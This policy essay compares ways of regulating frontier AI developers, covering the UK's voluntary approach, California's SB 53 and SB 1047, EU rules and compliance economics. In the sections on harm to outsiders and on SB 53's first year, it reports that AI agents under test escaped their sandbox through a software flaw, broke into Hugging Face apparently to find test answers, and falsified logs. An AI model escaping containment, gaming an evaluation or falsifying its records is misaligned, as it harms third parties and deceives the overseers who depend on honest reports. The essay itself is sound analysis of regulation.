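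The commitment to publish a framework is the easiest to check. It is harder to tell whether a company follows its framework, partly because the commitments leave many details unspecified. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety report on the model until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute could not be settled because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

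*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored 16 companies on an earlier set of eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

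The low score for security means that outsiders had no evidence that 11 companies had kept the promise. These companies may have protected their models without saying so, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences.

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if competitors carried on. That may well be true, but it is also a reason to doubt any voluntary promise that would put a company at a serious disadvantage. Voluntary commitments have worked reasonably well when they require relatively little of a developer, such as publishing documents or letting AISI test models, but there is much less evidence that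 they would stop a profitable release.

### British financial regulation before 2008

Britain has relied heavily on principles before. In the years before the financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks partly through 11 short principles, one of which required a firm to maintain adequate financial resources. In 2007 the FSA announced that it would rely more on such principles and less on detailed rules, and would give senior managers more freedom to decide how to meet the principles.

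In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The bank had financed long mortgages with short-term borrowing, and it ran out of money when lenders stopped renewing its loans. The FSA's review in 2008 found that its supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about this weakness, and that it had assigned too few people to supervise the bank. A year later the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

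Critics of the British approach to AI can compare it to the FSA's regulation of banks. The FSA trusted banks to interpret broad principles sensibly, even though they had strong commercial reasons not to, and the public paid to rescue them.

Defenders of principles-based regulation attribute the FSA's failure in the crisis to weak supervision and argue that longer rules would not have corrected it. Legal scholar Julia Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) distinguishes between having principles in a rulebook and supervising firms in a way that uses them. Banks already had long, detailed international rules on how much capital to hold, and Northern Rock met them weeks before it collapsed. American banks also failed, although their rulebook was more detailed.

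The defenders have the stronger argument about the wording of rules. When Britain replaced the FSA in 2013, it kept the principles and made supervision stricter, and in 2023 the FCA added another principle, the Consumer Duty. But their argument offers little reassurance about AI. The FSA licensed every bank, could demand its records and employed well over 2,000 people, and it still missed the danger at Northern Rock. Britain has no comparable supervisor to apply its AI principles to frontier developers. If principles need good supervision to work, Britain has adopted the easier part, the principles, without the supervision they depend on.

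### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could supply some of that supervision. It updates rules from 2018 on the computer systems behind essential services, and had little to do with AI when the government introduced it in November 2025. Howse (2026) reports in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* that peers and MPs complained of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill. Two peers, Beeban Kidron and Tim Clement-Jones, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its definition of digital services, to find out whether the definition already included generative AI. UK Parliament's list of proposed changes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, includes their amendment.

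In October 2026 the government added its own clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would most likely reach a foreign developer through the supply chain. Under the original bill, a regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier if it directly supplies an essential service and a failure of its systems could cause serious disruption. According to QinetiQ's *The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a supplier can be designated even if it serves only one regulated organisation, and it can make its case and appeal. The bill also covers companies established abroad if they provide relevant services in Britain, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

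OpenAI could therefore fall within the law if an electricity network used one of OpenAI's agents to balance supply and demand, and a fault in the agent could cut off power to a city. Designating OpenAI would be much harder if the network's employees only used ChatGPT to write emails. Smith argued that a company's use of an open-weight model could also bring the model's developer into scope. This is less certain, because a developer that only publishes weights online may not be supplying the company directly.

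Besides inspecting companies and ordering tests, ministers could impose sanctions on developers that refuse, according to Smith. The government has described a more modest aim. It wants to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, Telecompaper reported. A week before the government tabled the clause, the Cabinet Office said it was considering how organisations could report near misses and how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control.

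Smith objected that the government tabled the clause too late for Parliament to examine it properly, and that it would give ministers very broad discretion. Even supporters of regulation might share the concern about discretion. In February, the technology industry's trade body, techUK, had already complained in its *Briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) that the bill left too much to secondary legislation, which Parliament can rarely amend. The AI clause leaves ministers even more to decide later.

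Smith also feared that developers would respond by releasing models later in Britain, and cited GovAI's study of delayed releases. That study only weakly supports the argument, since GovAI mostly blamed data protection law for the delays. A developer might still hesitate to sell to a British power station if the sale gave ministers a right to inspect it. The clause could then make essential services slower to adopt AI, including AI that would help defend them.

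The clause leaves out much of what worries people about frontier AI. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon may have no connection with the computer systems of an essential service, and a developer that keeps its best model for internal research does not supply it to anyone. The clause could partly fill a few of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed, such as access to models and incident reporting, but only for some developers and some dangers.

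The rest of the bill would help with reporting. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that regulated organisations would have to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, with copies to the NCSC. They would also have to report some incidents that had compromised a system's security but not yet interrupted the service. If an AI agent broke into a water company's network and did no damage, British officials should still hear about it, though normally from the water company rather than the agent's developer.

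The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. After that, ministers would still have to consult industry and write the secondary legislation.

They would also have to be willing to use their powers. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate technology companies as critical to the financial system, so that financial regulators can set rules for them and investigate them. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies, more than a year after the scheme began.

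### Japan, Singapore, India and Australia

Several other countries have also avoided general duties on frontier developers, although they have done so in different ways.

| | Main approach | Binding elements | What happens if a developer refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025 and voluntary guidelines for business | A general duty to cooperate with government policy, without penalties | The government can investigate, give advice and publicise the problem |
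| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and a public testing toolkit | Existing laws and sector rules, such as those for banks | Sector regulators can act against companies they supervise |
| India | National guidelines of November 2025 | Existing laws, plus rules of 2026 on labelling AI-generated content | Authorities can act under those laws, mainly against online platforms |
| Australia | National AI plan of December 2025 | Existing laws on consumers, privacy and online safety | Existing regulators can act within their fields |

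The Japanese government expects the country's companies to follow its advice even when the law sets no penalty. This may work well for a Japanese company that deals with the same ministry for decades. A developer in San Francisco has less reason to worry about the ministry's opinion, unless it wants government contracts or has many customers in Japan.

Singapore puts more effort into practical tools. Its AI Verify software, released in 2022, lets a company test its own system against a set of principles and show the results to customers. In January 2026 Singapore also published a framework for AI agents, well before most governments had one. Companies can use both to demonstrate good conduct, but neither does much about a company that chooses not to examine its own systems.

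India decided in its 2025 guidelines that it did not yet need a separate AI law. But within a few months it introduced binding rules requiring online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video. Like Britain after the Grok affair, India found that to keep relying on existing law for most of AI, it had to amend that law when a particular harm became urgent.

Australia came closest to choosing binding rules instead. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping, and suggested that they also cover general-purpose models. In its December 2025 plan, the government dropped the guardrails in favour of existing laws and regulators, and promised an AI safety institute to advise those regulators. Australian officials will therefore be able to study frontier models but, like their British counterparts,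 will mostly need the developers' agreement.

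## Statutory duties for frontier developers

A law on frontier AI would put duties on the few companies that train the most capable models and give a public body the power to enforce those duties. The case for such a law depends on five premises. Someone who rejects one of them might still want a narrower law.

### Harm to outsiders

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models' only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown flaw in it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in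 the test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it.

A developer bears only part of the cost of such harm. Suppose that a company worth $300 billion could remove a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. Removing that risk is worth $10 billion to the world as a whole, but at most $3 billion to the company's owners, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. They would therefore refuse to pay $5 billion for a safeguard that is worth twice that to the world.

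Courts already make companies pay for the damage they cause, as opponents of a new law can point out. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the state is suing OpenAI over the attack under laws much older than frontier AI. Liability works reasonably well for a hacked company that can prove its losses and identify the culprit, but badly for a pandemic. No court could recover $1 trillion from a $300 billion company, and the victims might never learn which model the attacker had used.

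### What developers know

OpenAI told California's lawyers that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI then refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents. If governments have not heard of incidents, they cannot warn possible victims about them and will struggle to write good rules.

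Companies share a lot voluntarily. AISI gets access to models by agreement, and OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. According to Mission Local, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI thought the researchers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures.

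A duty to report would not close this gap entirely, because officials may not know what to ask for, but it would make keeping quiet riskier for a company.

### Pressure from competitors

A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. Scott Wiener's office argued in a California Senate press release that SB 53 would "establish a level playing field" by turning such commitments into law.

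Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, since accidents frighten customers. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra until it had stronger security, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. But the pause came within weeks of a widely reported attack by OpenAI's own agents, when the commercial case for caution was unusually strong. A legal minimum would still apply after the publicity had faded, though only to competitors within the law's reach.

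### Faults that customers cannot fix

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, GovAI's study of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), argues that developers are better placed than their customers to find and deal with dangerous capabilities. A developer can change the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests, while a hospital that buys access to the model can do neither. The study adds, more speculatively, that if most applications come to depend on a few models, the effects of one fault could spread as widely as those of a large bank's failure.

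Ritchie and colleagues pointed out that most regulation covers both a technology and its use, in response to the common argument that governments should regulate only what people do with AI. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor still has to prescribe it properly. Aircraft manufacturers, airlines and pilots each have their own duties.

That is a good answer to anyone who wants to regulate only uses, but it does not settle how demanding the developer's duties should be. An aircraft manufacturer knows roughly what its customers will do with a plane, whereas people keep finding uses for a general-purpose model that its developer never considered.

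### Promises that companies can change

Companies can drop voluntary commitments when keeping them becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. The objection to writing such commitments into law is that companies need to be able to change them. A test that made sense in 2023 may be useless now, and a statute might force companies to keep running it.

California tried to avoid this by letting each developer write its own safety framework, which the state can enforce. A company may revise its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the extra safeguards its framework required, according to Fortune (2026).

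OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". Whoever was right, a company that writes its own rules can write them loosely and explain afterwards what they meant. The fifth premise therefore supports duties that a legislature or regulator defines more strongly than it supports a law like California's.

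### Acting too early

Opponents' first argument against a statute is about timing, and even supporters of regulation take it seriously. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53. A government that acts too soon may entrench policies that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

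Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein think the EU acted too soon. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* summarises their argument that the AI Act is a "rigidity trap", with rules that took years to negotiate and are so hard to adjust that removing parts of them has proved easier. They prefer the American approach, in which states and sector regulators act when a specific danger appears, and other states can copy what works.

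The postponement of the high-risk rules fits the study's account well, because the EU delayed those rules instead of correcting them. The duties on general-purpose models fit it less well, because the EU left them in place and put most of the detail in a Code of Practice that it can revise without changing the Act. The study's preferred alternative also consists largely of state statutes. The study therefore supports keeping a statute short and easy to amend much more strongly than it supports having no statute.

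The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* draws a similar conclusion from SB 53, arguing that disclosure leaves more room to experiment than technical requirements or approval before release. Singer and colleagues also see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Most proposals use computing power to decide which models to cover. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the computation behind the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024, doubling about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in roughly 19 months, less time than many bills take to become law.

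Their own proposal shows how quickly a compute threshold can become outdated. In July 2025 they suggested covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and said no released model had used that much. But Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were already on sale, and CSIS lists both above that level.

They also suggested a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth as many operations as the largest model. If the largest had used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and it would rise as larger models were trained. The disadvantage is that a model could cease to be covered because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though the first model was no safer than before.

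A computation threshold can also miss dangerous models. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, he warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A regulator could deal with both problems if legislators trusted it with the discretion to revise the threshold and designate individual models, both of which the European Commission can do.

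### What compliance costs

In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a paper for the think tank ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act burdens American companies with significant compliance costs and helps their Chinese competitors. The paper contains many figures, but none is an estimate of compliance costs. The table traces these figures and an older, often-cited estimate to their origins.

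| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover | The Act's maximum for banned uses of AI; the maximum for general-purpose models is 3% | The price of breaking the law |
| AI as less than 5% of Microsoft's turnover | Projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion, divided by total revenue of $281.7 billion | How much of Microsoft's business the Act could affect, at most |
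| American chatbots' share of European traffic, over 95% | Counts of web traffic | Who would bear the costs |
| €31 billion over five years | A 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF | The cost of the draft rules on high-risk uses |

Nagrath's point about fines depends heavily on which maximum applies. Microsoft's largest possible fine would be about $19.7 billion at 7%, well above its AI revenue, but about $8.5 billion at 3%, the limit for a general-purpose model. The smaller fine is still huge, but a company can avoid it by following the law.

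The €31 billion estimate draws on research for the European Commission, which found that compliance might raise the cost of a high-risk system by up to 17%. The Center for Data Innovation applied that percentage to AI investment in general. The original researchers objected that they expected only about a tenth of systems to be high-risk. The 2021 draft law also had no duties for general-purpose models, so the estimate does not include the cost of such duties.

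There is no good estimate of the total cost of complying with a statute, but smaller developers would find it hardest to afford. If testing, documents and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with sales of $500 million would spend 4% of its revenue on compliance, while one with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1%. Large companies might welcome such a law because it holds back smaller rivals. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported.

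We can't judge the amendments by OpenAI's motives. A legislature can also exempt small companies, as California largely does for those with less than $500 million in revenue, but a small developer with a dangerous model then has few duties.

Ritchie and colleagues added that doing nothing could also be harmful. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did lasting damage to public trust in American nuclear power, and a large AI accident might damage trust in AI in the same way.

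### Whether regulators are up to it

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether each of 27 possible safety measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, including attacks with biological weapons and disruption of critical services. Between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would work. For outside audits before release, the range was 62% to 87%. Support was lower, at 51% to 78%, for red lines set by a third party that would trigger an immediate halt.

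The survey asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, an assumption the sceptics doubt. Only 7.9% of the sample worked in industry. The answers were opinions, since hardly anyone had yet tried most of these measures under a legal duty.

California has much less capacity than the survey assumed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI wants stronger regulation, but opponents could use the same facts to argue that a law gives false comfort if nobody can check compliance. Britain would start from a better position because AISI's staff already test frontier models.

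### Resilience instead of model rules

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will do more to determine its effects. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, a government might protect more people by helping hospitals fix their software than by regulating the companies that make models.

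The Hugging Face attack gives them some support. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without outside help. OpenAI realised only days later that its own test had caused it. Good defences also work against open-weight models and foreign developers' models, whichever law applies to them.

But Hugging Face, unlike a village surgery, is a technology company with its own security staff. The California Attorney General's Office also objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A reporting duty would also help with the resilience work that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want governments to do, because a hospital can prepare much better for a new kind of attack if the developer has to report it. Their argument is strongest against a government that passes a statute and neglects everything else.

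### The powers that SB 1047 lost

SB 1047 was the most ambitious frontier AI bill that an American legislature has passed. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a shutdown mechanism before training a model. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the industry and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

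Eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling the risks it was meant to address "hypothetical". After vetoing it, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed the report in part, but it relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims.

The shutdown requirement lost the most support, and CSIS found it in none of the newer state bills. States also dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the proposed board, and the duty on computing companies to verify their customers' identities, but Illinois kept outside audits. Overall, the states kept disclosure duties and dropped powers to block companies' actions.

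Legislators also weakened SB 53 before it passed. Late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept risk assessments of internal models out of public view (California Assembly, 2025). Another change narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that had caused harm. Within a year, this narrow definition had become the law's most criticised feature.

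### SB 53's first year

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the incidents developers must report. Most involve injury or other serious harm, and the attack had injured nobody.

One category of reportable incident covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but it excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents had falsified some of their activity logs, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the incident was arguably reportable. The state did not accept that argument. The law did not apply to the escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed either.

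Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because the bill was broader and would have required reports within 72 hours. But it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or expensive modifications of such models, and OpenAI has not published those figures. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna still wanted federal regulation instead.

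Nobody outside the state government and the companies can say how well developers comply with SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027. New York's RAISE Act has no compliance record yet because it does not take effect until January.

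The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more active. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued the company in November, alleging that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The state is seeking penalties and a court order to remove the danger.

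The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still come up in the case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes. Opponents of new statutes can point out that the state could act under old laws. Supporters can answer that the state acted four months after the attack, and that it says OpenAI is still withholding information that a better reporting duty would have produced.

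On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports stricter regulation, said in *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, that AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been in the first place.

### One model under five designs

Suppose a Californian developer with $3 billion in revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Three weeks before release, its testers discover that the model can find unknown flaws in the software that controls water pumps and exploit them without help, though nobody has been hurt. The legal consequences depend on the kind of statute in force.

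| Design | What triggers the duty | What the developer must do | What the regulator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Computing power, often with a revenue threshold | Publish and follow its own safety framework | Nothing in advance; it can seek penalties if the company breaks its framework |
| Mandatory testing | A covered model, usually before release | Let outsiders test the model or check the company's work | Nothing, unless the law says what follows from a bad result |
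| Prior approval | A planned release | Satisfy the regulator that the risk is acceptable | The release |
| Duties on the company | The company's size or its spending on AI research | Manage the risks of all its models, including internal ones | Unsafe practices, such as badly contained tests |
| Principles-based regulator | A threshold that the regulator can revise | Meet broad duties on safety, security and transparency | Whatever its enforcement powers cover |

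Under a **publication duty** such as SB 53's, the developer compares the discovery with its own framework. If the framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, the developer has to add them. If it doesn't, the developer can release the model on schedule and publish a summary of the risks the same day.

The state might hear about the model earlier, because large developers send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but water companies would get no warning. The summaries are normally due only every three months, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), so they could reach the state after the release.

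Mandatory testing would give the public better evidence. An outside team might find that users could bypass a model's new safeguard in an afternoon, but the developer could still release the model unless the law attached a consequence to that finding. At the US federal level, even the testing is voluntary. CSIS notes that five developers have agreed to let the government's testing centre examine their models before release.

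**Prior approval** would keep the model off the market until the regulator was satisfied, giving water companies time to repair their systems. OpenAI itself called for licensing in 2023. In spring 2026 the White House considered a process for proving that the most capable models were safe before release, but its June order made participation voluntary.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that someone would use the unmodified model in a serious attack, the damage *H*, the share *s* of that damage that the delay would prevent, and the total cost *C* of waiting. The delay pays if

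p × s × H > C

In a hypothetical case, an attack would cause $20 billion in damage, delaying the model's release by eight weeks would prevent 60% of that damage, and the delay would cost the developer and its customers $80 million. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the delay prevents $120 million of expected damage and is worthwhile. If the chance is 0.5%, it prevents only $60 million, and the regulator should allow the release. Nobody can estimate the chance of an attack that precisely for a new kind of model, so approval would depend on the regulator's judgement. A delay would also hold back people who could have used the model to defend their systems.

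Requiring approval before release would also not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. Duties on the company address that danger better because they would apply to the imagined model as soon as it existed. The regulator could require the developer to contain it properly even if it never went on sale. A threshold based on revenue or spending would also cover a large company's smaller models, but it would miss a start-up that reached the same capability on a small budget.

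SB 27, another California bill of 7 December, takes this idea much further. According to Mowshowitz, it would limit the share of computing power that companies can devote to AI research, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in developing their successors. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Mowshowitz supports the bill, but says he would not have done so a year earlier because he would have worried that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

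### A principles-based regulator for Britain

The fifth design is Ritchie and colleagues' proposal for Britain. Parliament would give frontier developers three duties: not to impose intolerable risks on society when they develop or deploy a model, to protect their models from theft, and to give relevant information to regulators, users and companies that build on the models. Developers would decide how to meet these duties, and an independent regulator with its own experts would judge whether they had done so.

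AISI would remain separate and advise the regulator, as the National Cyber Security Centre advises others on security. Ritchie and colleagues feared that developers would cooperate less with AISI if it could also punish them. Keeping AISI separate would preserve what works in the current arrangement, though developers might become more guarded anyway once they knew that its findings could reach a regulator.

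For the model that can attack water pumps, the regulator could ask AISI whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. If AISI's testers got past them easily, the regulator could tell the company that releasing the model would break its safety duty, without needing a rule about water pumps or even cyberattacks. Because the first duty covers development, the regulator could also ask how the company was containing the model during tests.

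The difficulty is the word "intolerable". A developer facing an expensive delay would argue that its model fell short of that, and the regulator would have to defend its judgement in court. Parliament could help by requiring the regulator to publish thresholds in advance, but each threshold would make the system more like the detailed rulebook it was meant to avoid. The proposal also leaves Parliament to decide whether "enforcement actions" include an order to stop a release. Without that power, Britain would have more information than it does now but otherwise much the same system.

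Ritchie and colleagues took the economic objection seriously. They replied that most of the gains from AI will come from using it rather than developing it, so prudent rules for a few developers need not hold back the rest of the economy. This argument is less reassuring if a developer responds by keeping its best model out of Britain, because British companies would then be unable to use it. They accepted that this could happen, so they proposed building on what developers already do under the Seoul commitments and EU law.

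Such duties would change little at first. They would matter most when a developer's own judgement of a model differed from the regulator's.

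## Whether one country can set terms for foreign developers

A British regulator with such powers would mostly have to use them on American companies. In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave this as a reason not to legislate. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds thought a legal step would be "counterproductive" if it made Britain lose access to frontier models. He added that these models come first from the United States and later from China, so this was "not something any one country could pass a law for".

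*UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Guardian report that officials also fear a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. Liam Byrne, whose committee listed the ten gaps in Britain's framework, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The case against a law therefore rests on three predictions: developers would withhold models from Britain, AISI would see new models later or not at all, and the race between American and Chinese companies would continue anyway. Each could be right or wrong independently of the others, and how strongly each counts against a law depends on the kind of law.

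### What ministers have said

Ministers sounded more open to legislation in the autumn. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

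On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that international principles should come before a British AI bill, and gave no timetable for the bill. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) also reported that he accepted both that governments might need to introduce safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027 and that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not fully deal with the challenges of AI.

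The government's advisers have become more worried. AISI told Burnham in a letter that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, head of the intelligence service MI6, called for developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before release. Metreweli compared such testing with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted it to cover open-weight models too, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds rejected making the tests a legal duty.

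### Slowing the race and protecting the market

Reynolds is right that Parliament cannot slow the global AI race. If Britain banned the training of very large models, American and Chinese companies would train them at home. That is a strong argument against a law meant to slow AI development everywhere, but a much weaker one against mandatory testing. Britain requires safety approval for cars designed in Germany and Japan, and this protects people on British roads even though it does not slow the car industry worldwide.

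Byrne's reply relies on that difference. South Korea, which has fewer people than Britain, has shown that one country can pass a law of this kind, but the law's fines are too low to show whether developers would accept one with serious penalties.

Setting terms of sale has limits too. Parliament can't use them to control a model that its developer doesn't sell in Britain, even though someone abroad could use that model to attack a British hospital. They also do little about weights that anyone can download from a foreign website. If a developer does sell in Britain, any fault it fixes to get British approval will probably be fixed elsewhere too, for the same reasons that some EU rules spread.

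The industry is also less foreign than Reynolds suggested. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices there. Parliament could put duties on the work done in those offices and let inspectors enter them. A developer might respond by moving researchers abroad, but it would risk losing the ones who didn't want to go.

### When a threat to withhold models is credible

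A company that dislikes a bill has good reason to threaten to leave, because the threat carries little risk and may work. The company may not follow through if the bill becomes law. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

Companies sometimes carry out such threats. In August 2023 Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada because a new law would have made it pay publishers. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for cloud backups after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to the backups. Both companies stayed in those countries but held back one product. Both probably feared that other governments would make the same demand if they gave in.

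Four quantities affect the decision to withhold a new model from Britain:

- **R** is the profit the company would lose by withholding it.
- **K** is what the British duty would cost a company that had to start from nothing.
- **e** is the share of that work the company has already done for the EU.
- **F** is the expected cost of setting a precedent, because other countries may copy a duty once the company has accepted it.

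The company gains by releasing the model in Britain if

R > (1 − e) × K + F

The table compares two duties, using invented figures in millions of pounds. F is based on the assumptions that accepting the duty makes other countries 20 percentage points more likely to impose it, and that complying in those countries would cost ten times as much as in Britain.

| | Light duty | Costly duty |
|---|---|---|
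| What the law requires | Access for testers and incident reports | Approval before release, with a wait of about three months |
| Cost from nothing (K) | 10 | 100 |
| Share already done for the EU (e) | 80% | 10% |
| Remaining cost in Britain | 2 | 90 |
| Cost of the precedent (F) | 20% × 10 × 2 = 4 | 20% × 10 × 90 = 180 |
| Total cost | 6 | 270 |
| Profit at stake (R) | 300 | 300 |
| Decision | Release | Release, but only just |

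If the 20 points became 25, the costly duty would come to £315 million and the company would withhold the model, while the light duty would come to only £7 million. Even if accepting the light duty raised the chance of copying from zero to certainty, it would cost £22 million. Fear of a precedent can therefore make a threat credible when the duty is expensive, but it has very little effect when the duty is cheap.

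R is the profit the company would lose by withholding its new model from Britain, not its whole British profit. The loss is small if customers would keep paying for last year's model, and much larger if they would switch to a competitor that released its own new model there. The threat to withhold is therefore most credible when every leading developer dislikes the duty enough to do the same, though each would then be tempted to release its model and take the whole market.

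Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world economy, so foreign developers have less profit at stake there than in the EU, and Britain has less room to impose expensive requirements on them.

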